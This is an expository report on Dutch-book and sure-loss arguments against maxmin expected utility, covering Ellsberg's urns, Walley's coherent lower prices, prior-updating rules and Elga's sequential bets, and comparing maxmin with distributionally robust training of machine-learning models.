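# Sure-loss and Dutch-book arguments against maxmin expected utility, applied to trained predictors

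## Bets, sets of probabilities and worst-case training

Maxmin expected utility is a rule for choosing between options when the probabilities are in doubt. A person who follows it starts with a set of probability distributions she considers possible, calculates each option's expected utility under every distribution, and chooses the option whose lowest expected utility is highest. Economists study the rule as a model of ambiguity aversion, the dislike of betting when the odds are unknown.

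Critics of maxmin expected utility argue that an opponent who knows how a follower of the rule chooses can arrange bets that leave her poorer whatever happens, or that lead her to turn down free money. Such arguments are an old test in the theory of rational belief, where a set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. Machine-learning engineers use a similar formula when they train a model to keep its errors low under the worst data distribution in some set, and the model's probabilities are pessimistic in a similar way. Whether anyone can exploit those probabilities depends on what the betting arguments establish and on how people use them.

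### Gambles, prices and the Dutch book

A gamble is a payoff that depends on which state of the world is true. For example, a contract that pays 1 if it rains tomorrow and 0 if it does not is a gamble on two states. Payoffs here are in units of linear utility, so a gain of 2 is exactly twice as good as a gain of 1, and an even chance of 2 is exactly as good as 1 for certain. Bradley (2012), in *Dutch Book Arguments and Imprecise Probabilities*, gets the same effect by assuming that bettors are risk-neutral and that their utility is linear in money. This assumption is harmless for small stakes and doubtful for large ones. It lets us add the values of separate bets. Without it, someone might refuse a second bet only because the first had already put enough money at risk, and her refusal would tell us nothing about her probabilities.

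Bruno de Finetti made the argument that ties prices to probabilities in *La prévision* (1937), and Frank Ramsey had independently reached much the same argument. In the version Wheeler gives in *A Gentle Approach to Imprecise Probability*, a bettor names a price μ for each of a finite number of gambles and agrees to trade at that price in either direction. Her opponent then picks a number c for each gamble. If c is positive, she buys c units, and if c is negative, she sells |c| units. A gamble X therefore brings her c(X − μ), and her net result is the sum of these amounts over all the gambles. De Finetti identified a person's degree of belief with her two-sided price, the price at which she is willing both to buy and to sell. For example, to believe a statement S to degree 0.7 is to be willing both to buy and to sell, for 0.70, a contract that pays 1 if S is true and 0 otherwise.

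The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the simplest case of prices that guarantee a loss. The bettor prices contracts on S and not-S at 0.51 each, and the opponent sells her both.

| Trade | Result if S is true | Result if S is false |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the contract on S for 0.51 | +0.49 | −0.51 |
| Buy the contract on not-S for 0.51 | −0.51 | +0.49 |
| Total | −0.02 | −0.02 |

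She has paid 1.02 for a package that is worth exactly 1. The opponent needed no opinion about S, only her prices.

If her prices for the contracts on S and not-S are p and q, and the opponent chooses the same c for both, her net result is c(1 − p − q) whether or not S is true, because exactly one of the contracts pays out. If p + q is above 1, a positive c gives her a sure loss. If p + q is below 1, a negative c does. She avoids a sure loss on these two contracts only when their prices sum to 1. The same argument with three contracts, on A, on B and on "A or B", where A and B exclude each other, shows that the price of "A or B" must equal the sum of the other two.

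Conversely, if all her prices are expected values under a single probability distribution, no Dutch book exists. Every package the opponent can assemble then has an expected value of zero under that distribution, whereas a package that lost her money in every state would have a negative one. Wheeler states the full result, that two-sided prices avoid a sure loss if and only if they obey the axioms of finitely additive probability. Under these axioms, no event has a negative probability, a certain event has probability 1, and the probabilities of mutually exclusive events add.

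The sure-loss argument depends largely on requiring the bettor to sell at the price she would pay. Suppose exactly one of two contracts will pay 1, and she will pay at most 0.45 for either. If she must also sell at 0.45, an opponent can buy both from her for 0.90 and collect 1, so she loses 0.10 for certain. If her selling price (upper price) can exceed her buying price (lower price), she can avoid this loss by asking at least 0.50 for each contract.

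### Ellsberg's urn and the worst prior

Some people's choices fit no probability distribution. Daniel Ellsberg published the best-known examples in 1961, and *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) describes one of them. Two urns each hold 100 balls, and every ball is red or black. Urn A holds 50 of each colour, and the mix in urn B is unknown. A person can win $100 by betting on the colour of a ball drawn from one of the urns. Many people have no preference between the colours in either urn, but would rather bet on urn A than on urn B, whichever colour they have to name.

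No probability p of drawing black from urn B can explain this. Someone who prefers black from A to black from B must think that p is below one half, and someone who prefers red from A to red from B must think that 1 − p is below one half, but p and 1 − p cannot both be below one half. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, insisted that such choices are deliberate and orderly. He explained them by saying that people who do not expect the worst still act as if bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than they are in their best estimates.

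The explanation that Gilboa and Schmeidler adopt is that a person facing urn B has too little information to form a single prior, meaning a probability distribution held before any draw. She treats a set of priors as possible and, being averse to uncertainty, values each bet at its minimum expected utility over the set. In the form that became standard after their article appeared in a journal in 1989, the value of an option f is

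V(f) = min over p in C of E_p[u(f)]

Here C is the set of priors, u is the utility of the outcome, and E_p[u(f)] is the expected utility of f when the states have the probabilities in p. She picks the option with the highest V.

Suppose winning is worth 1, losing is worth 0, and she allows the share of black balls in urn B to lie anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7. She then values a bet on black from urn B at 0.3, because the worst prior for that bet puts the share of black balls at 0.3. She also values a bet on red from urn B at 0.3, but the worst prior for that bet puts the share of black balls at 0.7, so no single prior accounts for both values. Either bet on urn A is worth 0.5 to her, so her choices match the pattern.

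Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that the maxmin formula describes exactly those people whose preferences satisfy a short list of axioms. Most of the axioms are familiar from ordinary expected utility theory: preferences are complete and transitive, they have no jumps, and an option that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall. The classical independence axiom also requires that someone who prefers f to g still prefers f when both are mixed with any third option h in the same proportion, where a mixture means that a coin toss decides which of the two payoffs she gets in each state. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when h pays the same in every state. They add an axiom of uncertainty aversion, under which someone who is indifferent between f and g likes a mixture of them at least as much as either.

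Let f be the bet on black from urn B and g the bet on red from urn B. If a fair coin decides between them, the chance of winning is one half whatever is in the urn, so the mixture is worth 0.5, while f and g are worth 0.3 each. Under the classical axiom, indifference between f and g would make the mixture exactly as good as g. Mixing two uncertain bets can cancel the uncertainty, and the classical axiom rules out valuing this hedge. Mixing a bet with a constant payoff hedges nothing, so the weaker axiom can keep independence for such mixtures. If the person is not indifferent among all options, her preferences also fix the set C uniquely.

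Wheeler illustrates an odd consequence of this caution with an example from the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld. Suppose the same person can choose between f, g and a certain payment of 0.4. Maxmin favours the payment, since each bet has a minimum expected value of 0.3. But whatever the true share of black balls, one of the two bets has an expected value of at least 0.5. Under every prior in her set, one of the bets is therefore better than the payment. Isaac Levi's rival rule permits only options that are best under at least one prior in the set, so it allows both bets and excludes the payment. Defenders of maxmin can answer that she does not know which bet is better and that the payment protects her from picking wrongly, though no single prior in her set would lead to her choice.

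### Training against the worst distribution

Training a machine-learning model means searching for parameters, such as the weights of a neural network, that make its errors small. A loss function scores each error. For a classifier that outputs a probability, a common loss is larger when the model gave the true label a lower probability. The ordinary method picks the parameters with the lowest average loss on the training data. Engineers care about the loss on the data the model will be used on, but they rarely know the true distribution of those data, so they use the average training loss as a stand-in.

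Distributionally robust training replaces the single stand-in with a set. Bariletto, Nguyen and Ho (2025), in *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory*, give its most common form, which in slightly different letters is

minimise over θ the maximum over Q in U of E_Q[loss(θ, ξ)]

Here θ is the model's parameters, ξ is a data point (an input with its label), and U is the set of distributions the engineers want protection against. U might contain every distribution within a fixed distance of the training data, or every distribution that shares certain averages with it. The solution is the model with the lowest worst-case expected loss over U. Its outputs depend heavily on the least favourable distribution, which is the member of U whose best predictor has the highest expected loss.

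Group-robust training is the simplest case. The engineers divide the data into groups, such as patients from two hospitals, and let U contain every mixture of the two. The expected loss under a mixture is a weighted average of the two group losses, so its maximum over U is the higher of the two. Suppose one model has an average loss of 0.20 at the first hospital and 0.80 at the second, and another has 0.45 and 0.50. If nine patients in ten come from the first hospital, the overall averages are 0.26 and 0.455, so the first model is better under ordinary training. Group-robust training uses the worst-group losses, 0.80 and 0.50, so the second model is better under that objective.

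If loss is counted as negative utility, minimising the highest expected loss is the same as maximising the lowest expected utility, which is the maxmin rule. The parameters θ take the place of the option f, and the set U takes the place of the set of priors C. Gilboa and Schmeidler had already pointed out that if C is the set of possible distributions in a statistical problem, their axioms lead to the statistician Abraham Wald's minimax rule, which is to choose the procedure with the smallest worst-case loss when no prior is available. Bariletto and colleagues extend the correspondence beyond maxmin. Economists also have a softer rule under which implausible distributions count for less instead of being excluded, and some robust training methods use a penalty of the same form.

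The shared form does not make a model a chooser. Gilboa and Schmeidler derive the utility and the set of priors from a person's preferences over every available option. In training, engineers specify the loss and the set U, and an algorithm finds θ. If anyone resembles a maxmin chooser here, it is the engineers, who choose once, among models. The finished model turns an input into a number. It has no preferences between gambles and is not committed to trading at the number it outputs. The loss is also a score for predictions, which is different from the money someone wins or loses by betting on them. A model can therefore have the best possible worst-case score without its outputs being what a maxmin bettor would pay for any gamble.

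The sizes of the two sets also mean different things. As Bariletto and colleagues note, a large C in the economists' model can reflect either how little a person knows or how cautious she is. Engineers choose the size of U, often because it works well in testing. So a betting argument against a model trained with U needs an extra premise about somebody who acts on its outputs.

### Four meanings of "exploitable"

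In the literature on these arguments, "exploitable" refers to at least four different bad outcomes. An argument that establishes one does not establish the others, so this report uses a separate name for each.

A sure loss is the Dutch book already described, in which the bettor accepts trades that together lose her money in every state. The opponent needs to know only the prices at which she will trade.

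Forgoing a sure gain is milder than accepting a sure loss. The bettor turns down trades that together would have paid her in every state, but she ends up no poorer than she began. Suppose the person with urn B is offered the contract on black at 0.45 and later, separately, the contract on red at 0.45. Each contract is worth only 0.3 to her, so if she judges each offer by itself, she refuses both and passes up a certain profit of 0.10. Wheeler holds that a rational agent with separate buying and selling prices must avoid sure loss but may forgo a sure gain. People dispute whether this permission is reasonable, but that is a separate question from the one about Dutch books.

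A person may also pay to avoid her own later choice. For example, she makes a plan today, sees that she will want to abandon it after tomorrow's news, and pays 0.05 now to have the tempting alternative removed. She ends up 0.05 worse off than if she had kept to the plan without paying. She might still come out ahead overall, so this need not be a loss in the Dutch-book sense. A sophisticated person, who predicts her later choices and plans around them, may make this payment, but a naive person, who ignores how she will choose later, never does.

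Lastly, somebody may lose on average to a better-informed opponent. A trader who buys and sells at 0.50 a contract that pays out 70 per cent of the time loses an average of 0.20 per contract to a buyer who knows the true frequency, though she may win on any one contract. Her prices can still be coherent, with 0.50 for the event and 0.50 for its complement, and so pass de Finetti's test. She loses because she lacks information, and people with a single precise prior can lack it as easily as people with a set of priors.

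## Why a single round of bets cannot produce a sure loss

De Finetti's sure-loss argument assumes a bettor who buys and sells each bet at the same price. Peter Walley's *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) extends the argument to bettors whose buying and selling prices can differ. Some sets of prices still guarantee a loss, but no opponent can guarantee a loss for a bettor who takes all her prices from one fixed set of priors and receives no news between trades.

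### Buying prices, selling prices and coherence

Walley's lower price for a gamble X, written L(X), is the limit on what the bettor will pay for it. She buys X at any price below L(X) and sells it at any price above her upper price. Selling X for m changes her wealth by m − X, as does buying −X for −m. If she treats these two trades alike, her upper price for X equals −L(−X), so her lower prices determine her upper ones.

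In *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions*, Miranda derives the theory's requirements from three assumptions about which trades an agent accepts. The agent never accepts a trade that loses in every state. If she accepts a trade, she also accepts any other that pays more in every state. She also accepts any positive combination of trades that she accepts individually. This last assumption is reasonable only because payoffs are in units of linear utility.

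Her prices avoid sure loss if, for every finite list of gambles X_1, …, X_n and all quantities λ_1, …, λ_n that are zero or more,

max over states of ( λ_1[X_1 − L(X_1)] + … + λ_n[X_n − L(X_n)] ) ≥ 0

Each bracket is her gain or loss on one unit bought at its lower price. The condition rules out any package of purchases that loses her money in every state.

In Miranda's example, a game-show finalist, Jack, will draw a green, red or black ball from an urn. The ball's colour determines the value of each of three prizes, in thousands of euros.

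| Gamble | Green | Red | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize X | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Prize Y | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Prize Z | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Jack is willing to pay up to 5 for X and up to 5.5 for Y. Buying both at those prices costs him 10.5, and he collects 10 if the ball is green or red and 9 if it is black. He loses at least 0.5 whatever he draws, although he never offered to sell anything. So having separate buying and selling prices does not by itself protect a bettor from a sure loss.

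Suppose he lowers his price for Y to 4 and will sell Y only above 6. These prices avoid sure loss because both prizes pay 5 if the ball is red, so none of his trades loses money in that state and no combination of them can lose in all three. But his prices are still inconsistent. Buying X for 5 changes his wealth by +5, 0 and −5 in the three states, and selling Y for 5 would change it by +5, 0 and −4. The sale is at least as good in every state, so if he is willing to buy X for 5, he should also be willing to sell Y for anything above 5.

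Walley's stronger requirement, coherence, excludes this. Prices are coherent if no package of trades that the bettor accepts implies that she should pay more for some gamble X_0 than L(X_0). Formally, the maximum in the condition above must remain nonnegative even after we subtract λ_0[X_0 − L(X_0)] from the sum, for any X_0 and any λ_0 ≥ 0. With λ_0 = 0 this is the condition for avoiding sure loss. A bettor who avoids sure loss but is incoherent has set a price for some gamble that is lower than the trades she accepts imply.

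### A sure loss or a supporting probability

We can check a list of prices against every possible package by solving a linear program, which minimises or maximises a linear quantity under linear constraints. Nakharutai, Troffaes and Caiado (2018), in *Improved linear programming methods for checking avoiding sure loss*, start from the finite list of gambles f_1, …, f_n that the bettor accepts, such as each purchase X_i − L(X_i). The program minimises α over numbers α and quantities λ_i ≥ 0, subject to λ_1 f_1 + … + λ_n f_n ≤ α in every state. For given quantities, the smallest possible α is the package's best-case result. The empty package gives 0, so the minimum is 0 unless some package has a negative best case. In that case, α has no lower bound, because doubling the package's quantities doubles the loss.

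The linear program has a dual, a companion program built from the same numbers. Here the dual is a search for a probability distribution p under which every accepted gamble has an expected value of at least zero. Such a p exists exactly when the minimum in the original program is 0. This gives the envelope result that lower prices avoid sure loss if and only if some probability distribution gives every gamble an expected value at least as high as its lower price.

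As with two-sided prices, if such a p exists, every package of purchases at the lower prices has a non-negative expected value under p, so none can lose in every state. The converse, that such a p exists whenever no package loses in every state, follows from the dual program.

Jack's original prices fail the test because no distribution supports both a price of 5 for prize X and a price of 5.5 for prize Y. The expected value of X is at least 5 only if green is at least as probable as black. The expected value of Y is 5 − 5g + 4b, where g and b are the probabilities of green and black, and this cannot exceed 5 when g is at least b.

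More than one probability distribution supports a coherent bettor's prices, unless her buying and selling prices are equal. Wheeler (2021), in *Comment*, recounts that C. A. B. Smith showed that coherent lower prices are always the lowest expected values over some set of distributions, and that Walley strengthened this to an equivalence, so any prices of that form are coherent. A maxmin chooser's valuations have this form by definition, so her lower prices are coherent whatever set of priors she starts with.

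Natural extension is Walley's procedure for deriving a price for a new gamble from the prices a bettor already has. For Z, it is the highest μ for which buying Z at μ is at least as good, in every state, as some package of purchases she already accepts:

maximise μ subject to Z − μ ≥ λ_1[X_1 − L(X_1)] + … + λ_n[X_n − L(X_n)] in every state, with every λ_i ≥ 0

This is another linear program. With prices of 5 for X and 4 for Y, Jack should pay up to 2.8 for Z. Buying 0.2 units of Y at his price changes his wealth by −0.8, +0.2 and +1.0. Buying Z for 2.8 changes it by −0.8, +0.2 and +1.2, which is at least as good in every state. The dual calculation gives the same figure. Under the worst distribution for Z among those that support his prices for X and Y, green has probability 20 per cent and red 80 per cent, so Z is worth 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 3 = 2.8. If Jack's prices allowed a sure loss, the maximum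 would be infinite for every gamble, because he could add enough units of the losing package to make any price look acceptable.

### Why a fixed set of priors is safe

Let W be a maxmin chooser's total holdings, which have a payoff in each state, and let V(W) be their lowest expected value over her set of priors C. She accepts a trade T if V(W + T) is at least V(W). Suppose she starts with W_0, accepts n trades one after another, and ends with W_n. No trade she accepts lowers V, so V(W_n) ≥ V(W_0).

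Suppose the trades together lose her at least c > 0 in every state. Then W_n ≤ W_0 − c in every state, so E_p[W_n] ≤ E_p[W_0] − c for every p in C. Taking the minimum over C gives V(W_n) ≤ V(W_0) − c. This contradicts V(W_n) ≥ V(W_0), so the trades cannot lose her money in every state.

The proof holds whatever the size of C or the order of the offers, and whether or not she foresees them, so naive and sophisticated choosers are equally safe from a sure loss. It rules out only a loss in every state, so an opponent who knows what is in the urn can still win from her on average. It also requires that C stay the same from the first trade to the last, which may fail if news arrives in between.

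A chooser who ignores her holdings and judges each trade by itself is also safe. She accepts T only if V(T) is at least zero, so each trade she accepts has a non-negative expected value under every prior in C, and so does their sum. V(W + T) is never less than V(W) + V(T), because V(W + T) is calculated with a single prior for both W and T, while V(W) and V(T) can each be calculated with a different one. Any trade that passes her test therefore also passes the test based on total holdings, so she can switch between the tests without risking a sure loss.

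Both choosers need to be free to refuse bets. Bradley identifies the premise that removes this freedom in a version of the Dutch-book argument due to the computer scientist Joseph Halpern. The premise, which Bradley calls Complementarity, requires the bettor to be willing to take one side or the other of every bet. In his example, 30 of 100 marbles are red, and the other 70 are yellow or blue in unknown proportions. A very cautious bettor will pay nothing for a contract on yellow or on blue. Because she will not buy either contract at 0.10, Complementarity requires her to sell it at that price. She must also sell the contract on red at 0.40. She collects 0.60 in total and pays out 1 whichever color is drawn.

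Bradley answers that she may decline a bet on yellow for two reasons. She may have good evidence that yellow is unlikely, which is also a reason to bet against it, or hardly any evidence about yellow, which is no reason to bet either way.

A maxmin chooser can also suffer a sure loss if she is forced to either buy or sell. Suppose an urn holds balls of three colours, and she knows only that each colour's share is between 0 and 0.5. For each colour, her opponent offers a contract that pays 1 if a ball of that colour is drawn, and makes her either buy or sell it at 0.30. The worst expected result of buying one contract is −0.30, and the worst expected result of selling it is 0.30 − 0.50 = −0.20, so she sells. She sells the other two as well, even if she takes account of her earlier sales each time. She collects 0.90 and pays out 1 whichever colour is drawn. If she could refuse to bet, she would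 refuse the first sale, because it lowers V from 0 to −0.20.

### Selling at the buying price

Someone who can refuse any trade may still lose for certain if she mistakes a lower price for a selling price. Suppose between 30% and 70% of the balls in an urn are red and the rest are black. One ticket pays 100 if a red ball is drawn, another pays 100 if a black ball is drawn, and each has a lower price of 30. She takes 30 to be what a ticket is worth and sells one of each at 31, expecting a small gain on each. She collects 62 but must pay out 100 whichever ball is drawn, so she loses 38.

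Her first sale breaks the rule the proof depends on. She holds nothing at the start, so V is 0. After she sells the red ticket, she has 31 in cash and owes 100 if the ball is red. Under the worst prior for this position, the share of red is 0.7, so V is now 31 − 70 = −39. She should have asked for at least the upper price of 70. Two sales at 70 would have brought in 140 against a payout of 100.

Once she has sold the red ticket, selling the black one raises V from −39 to −38, so the second sale is not a mistake. V rises because she then owes 100 whichever ball is drawn, whereas before, her debt depended on the draw.

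As with the bets on urn B, each lower price comes from a different prior. The lower prices add up to 60, although the pair is worth 100 under every prior in the set. A buyer at these prices pays 60 for a certain 100, but a seller is certain to lose 40. Anyone who takes a single pessimistic number, from a person or a model, and both buys and sells at that price risks the same kind of loss.

### Selling a ticket one already owns

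Walley calls the upper price a selling price, and most later writers follow him. In Miranda's survey, Jack has drawn his ball and can sell the unseen prize to a rival finalist, and his upper price is the least he would accept. Maaß (2005), in *On Coherent Variability Measures and Conditioning*, objects that this treats two different trades as one. An owner who sells a ticket ends up with cash, while a short seller, who does not own the ticket, ends up owing an amount that depends on the state. The upper price −L(−X) is calculated from the position of someone who owes X, so Maaß concludes that it is a short-selling price.

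On Maaß's account, a person who owns only one red ticket values her holdings at 30 and should sell the ticket for any sum above 30. Her lowest selling price equals her highest buying price, so Maaß calls the lower price of a gamble its fair price. For someone who already holds W, Maaß sets the price of a further gamble Y at V(W + Y) − V(W), which always lies between the lower and upper prices of Y. The same reasoning gives the lowest price at which a maxmin chooser should sell a red ticket.

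| Holdings before the sale | Value V of the holdings | Least price for a red ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 70 |
| One red ticket | 30 | 30 |
| One black ticket | 30 | 70 |
| One red and one black ticket | 100 | 70 |

The owner of both tickets is certain to receive 100. If she prices each ticket as though it were the only one she had, and sells each at 31, she ends up with 62, a certain loss of 38, without selling anything short. If she instead sells the red ticket for 70, she has only the black ticket left, which she can sell for 30, bringing her total back to 100.

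Neither reading exposes her to a sure loss if she applies it consistently. An owner who demands 70 for her only ticket passes up sales that would have raised V, but no one can use her price to make her lose. An owner who accepts 31 is right only if she has counted everything else she holds. Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms concern preferences between whole options, with all their consequences, so pricing by total holdings fits them better. Walley's reading is more practical for someone who quotes prices to many customers and does not revise them after every trade. Maaß notes that Walley elsewhere describes upper prices as a model for bookmakers' odds.

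### The price of avoiding sure loss when the set changes

A person who learns something has to update her set of priors, and avoiding sure loss limits how she may do so. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (Gong and Meng, 2017) compares three updating rules on an old puzzle. One of three prisoners, A, B and C, will be released, each with probability 1/3. A asks the guard to name one of the other two who will not be released, and the guard truthfully names B. If A will be released, the guard could have named either B or C, and nobody knows how he would choose. Let d be the probability that he names B in that case. Given the guard's answer, the probability that A will be released is d/(1 + d), which can be anything from 0 to 1/2.

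The generalised Bayes rule updates every distribution in the set by Bayes' rule and keeps them all, so A's chance becomes the interval from 0 to 1/2. Dempster's rule divides the highest probability of the event and the evidence together by the highest probability of the evidence, which gives 1/2. The geometric rule does the same with the lowest probabilities and gives 0. By symmetry, each rule gives the same result if the guard names C.

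Under Dempster's rule, A's chance rises from 1/3 to 1/2 whatever the guard says. A bettor who follows it would sell a contract on A's release at 0.40 before the guard speaks and buy it back at 0.45 afterwards, for a sure loss of 0.05. The geometric rule allows the same kind of sure loss with the trades reversed. Gong and Meng prove that the generalised Bayes rule does not. Under any one prior, the original probability is a weighted average of the updated ones, so the updated intervals cannot all lie above the original interval or all below it.

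Wheeler concludes that if avoiding sure loss is a basic principle, Dempster's rule and the geometric rule should be rejected, except in special cases where they are guaranteed to respect it. He keeps the generalised Bayes rule and accepts dilation, in which an interval widens whatever the evidence turns out to be. In the puzzle, A's chance goes from exactly 1/3 to an interval of 0 to 1/2 after either answer. Wheeler attributes such cases to treating two events as independent when they are not, and he denies that they show any contradiction in the theory.

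Gong and Meng (2021), in *Rejoinder*, reply that the rule has a flaw as serious as incoherence. If somebody begins with no information and lets the probability of an event be anything from 0 to 1, her interval is still 0 to 1 after any evidence to which her set gives a lower probability above zero. Some priors in her set give the event a probability of zero, or as close to zero as one likes, and Bayes' rule leaves it at or near zero under them. If she instead starts with the interval from 0.01 to 0.99, and every prior makes the evidence 1,000 times as likely if the event is true as if it is false, her lower probability rises from 0.01 to about 0.91. She can avoid the problem by excluding the extremes at the start, but then she is claiming to know something, and Gong and Meng want a rule that works for people who claim to know nothing.

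Liu and Martin (2021), in *Comment*, argue that a different framework, inferential models, gives valid conclusions without exposing anyone to a sure loss. Gong and Meng reply that the framework's validity requirement can leave the interval from 0 to 1 as the only solution.

### The gap between the prices

Dilation is less of a problem for a bettor than a sure loss because, as Gong and Meng point out, a wider interval only keeps her out of the bet. But this is also the standard complaint against separate buying and selling prices, since a person with a wide gap between them rarely trades.

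In the extreme case, L(X) is the lowest payoff of X and the upper price is its highest payoff. These vacuous prices are coherent, so a bettor who uses them avoids every sure loss. But she will buy a ticket that pays 100 or nothing only at a price below 0 and sell it only at a price above 100, so she makes no trades.

Between this and a single probability there is a range of compromises. Nakharutai and colleagues describe a family of lower prices that mixes the expected value under one distribution p with the worst payoff:

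L(X) = (1 − δ) E_p[X] + δ min X

The prices are coherent for any weight δ from 0 to 1. Suppose p gives red a probability of 0.5. For the red ticket, a δ of 0.1 gives buying and selling prices of 45 and 55, a δ of 0.4 gives the prices of 30 and 70 used above, and a δ of 1 gives 0 and 100. The gap between the two prices is 100δ. If someone offers to buy or sell the ticket at 52, a bettor whose δ is 0.01 will sell, but a bettor with any of the other three values will not trade.

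Neither the sure-loss condition nor coherence gives any reason to prefer one δ to another. Miranda reports that Walley thought coherence might be too weak to capture everything that makes reasoning about probability rational, and that one could add further principles, such as symmetry. Bradley expects evidence to settle the width of a person's set of probabilities, which should narrow as she learns more until, in the ideal limit, it contains a single distribution. Under the generalised Bayes rule, that cannot happen if she starts from vacuous prices.

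## Two bets in a row and the sure gain refused

No opponent can force a sure loss on a maxmin chooser whose set of priors stays fixed, but the chooser may still refuse a sure gain. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, uses this possibility to argue that a perfectly rational person has a precise probability for every proposition.

Elga's opening example is a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Many philosophers think that this evidence supports only a range of probabilities, perhaps 10% to 80%, that the next object will be toothpaste. He asks how someone with such a range should bet.

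### A certain five dollars

Suppose a person's set of priors gives a proposition H, such as that it will rain tomorrow, every probability from 0.1 to 0.8. Elga offers her bet A, then offers bet B as soon as she has decided about A. The bets pay in dollars, and her utility is linear in dollars.

| Choice | If H is true | If H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −10 | +15 |
| Bet B | +15 | −10 |
| Both bets | +5 | +5 |
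| Neither bet | 0 | 0 |

She knows from the start that both offers are coming, and she learns nothing about H between them.

If H has probability x, A has an expected value of 15 − 25x and B has an expected value of 25x − 10. Someone with a single prior takes A if x is below 0.6 and B if x is above 0.4, so she always takes at least one. The person with the range refuses both if she applies maxmin to each bet separately, because A is worth −5 at its worst prior for H (0.8) and B is worth −7.5 at its worst prior (0.1). She gets nothing, although the two bets together would have paid her 5 whatever happened.

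She has passed up a sure gain, and her wealth is the same as before the offers. The bets are the urn B contracts on a larger scale. Taking A means paying 10 for 25 contracts that each pay 1 if H is false, and taking B means paying 10 for 25 contracts that each pay 1 if H is true. Each contract costs 0.40, which is more than her lower prices of 0.20 and 0.10. Together, one contract of each kind costs 0.80 and is certain to pay 1.

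Elga notes that such a pair of bets exists for any range wider than a single point. If her probabilities for H run from a to b, her lower prices for the contracts on H and on not-H are a and 1 − b, which add up to 1 − (b − a). If someone offers her both contracts at slightly more than those prices, she will pass up a certain gain of almost b − a. With a range from 0.1 to 0.8, she could forgo nearly 0.70 on each pair.

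The argument's main premise is that a perfectly rational person who knows the whole arrangement takes at least one bet. Elga says he has no further argument for it and asks readers to picture someone who refuses both. Some defenders of imprecise probabilities deny the premise. Isaac Levi held that nobody is obliged to use the same distribution in two separate decisions. Teddy Seidenfeld wrote that "cowards may be rational" in answer to an older taunt that only a coward would refuse both sides of a bet.

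Sud's (2013) *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences* reports a more principled reply by Jonathan Weisberg. A Dutch book reveals confused beliefs because the bettor's own probabilities commit her to calling a plainly unfair package of bets fair. Someone with a range of probabilities may have no view about whether A or B is fair, so her refusals do not show the same confusion. This explains why forgoing a gain is weaker evidence of irrational belief than accepting a loss, but it does not make refusing 5 dollars a good idea.

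### Working backwards from the second bet

A maxmin chooser who evaluates her total holdings and thinks ahead does not refuse the 5 dollars. Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, starts the calculation with the second bet, because the chooser's decision about A depends on what she will later do about B.

| Position when she decides about B | Worst value if she takes B | Worst value if she refuses B |
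|---|---|---|
| She holds A | 5 | −5 |
| She refused A | −7.5 | 0 |

If she has taken A, she will take B, since 5 is better than −5. If she has refused A, she will also refuse B, since 0 is better than −7.5. She can work this out before she decides about A, so she takes A and then B, which gives her a certain 5, rather than refusing A and getting 0.

To make this calculation, she must count her holdings and look ahead to her later choice. A naive chooser who counts her holdings but ignores the later choice compares −5 with 0 when Elga offers her A, and refuses it. She then holds nothing, so she refuses B too.

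The result does not depend on the numbers in this example. A sophisticated maxmin chooser who knows every offer in advance never forgoes a sure gain, provided that no news arrives between the offers. Without news, she ranks final holdings at every stage by their lowest expected value V over the same set of priors. At the last choice, she picks the option that leaves her with the highest V. At each earlier choice, she picks the option that leads to the highest V, given how she will choose later. She therefore ends up with the highest V that any combination of choices could have given her. Another combination that paid at least c > 0 more in every state would have a V at least c higher, so she would have chosen it instead.

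She can take A without being certain that B will follow. Suppose she thinks there is the same chance r of being offered B whether or not H is true. If she takes A, her worst expected value is 5r − 5(1 − r), or 10r − 5, so she takes it only if r is above one half. If B comes as a complete surprise, she refuses both bets. Sud sees nothing irrational in that, since she acted sensibly on the information she had. But a person with a single prior never refuses both bets, even if she doesn't know B is coming. She refuses A only if she thinks H has a probability of at least 0.6, in which case she accepts B when it is offered.

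Elga had included Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule among those that allow a person to refuse both bets, along with a rule by Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin. Under the second rule, a person rates each distribution for reliability, keeps the sufficiently reliable ones and applies maxmin to them. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (Elga, 2012), he withdraws the claim about Gärdenfors and Sahlin's rule. He credits the point to long correspondence with Seidenfeld and to Sahlin and Weirich, who defend the rule in *Unsharp sharpness*. He goes through the backward induction and agrees that maxmin escapes his argument. He still objects that maxmin sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information, which can happen only when news may arrive between choices.

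### Should holding A change the verdict on B?

The maxmin chooser takes B if she holds A and refuses it if she does not. Elga objects to rules that make a choice depend on earlier ones. He raises the objection against two proposals for saving imprecise probabilities, each of which forbids refusing both bets. Under the planning proposal, someone who refuses A must plan to take B and then follow the plan. Under the sequence proposal, refusing A and refusing B may each be rational even though refusing both is not.

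Elga's counterexample is Sally, who cares only about money and has a wide range of probabilities for rain. In one situation, she has refused A and now faces B. In the other, nobody offered her A. Taking B has the same monetary consequences in both situations, and so does refusing it. Elga concludes that rationality cannot require her to take B in the first situation and leave her free to refuse it in the second. He thinks a bare rule against breaking plans is no better than a superstition.

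Maxmin satisfies this requirement. Sally holds nothing in either situation, so she refuses B in both. To use the objection against maxmin, a critic has to compare Sally holding A with Sally holding nothing. B changes her wealth by +15 or −10 in either case, and her utility is linear, so the critic can say that owning A should not affect whether she accepts B.

Mahtani replies that the two situations differ in something the maxmin chooser cares about, because B is risky by itself but completes a safe profit when added to A. The money at stake also differs, which answers a critic who could object that Sally cares only about money and that minimum expected utility is just part of her rule. In both situations she chooses between a gamble that pays 15 or loses 10 and a certain amount, which is 5 if she holds A and 0 if she holds nothing.

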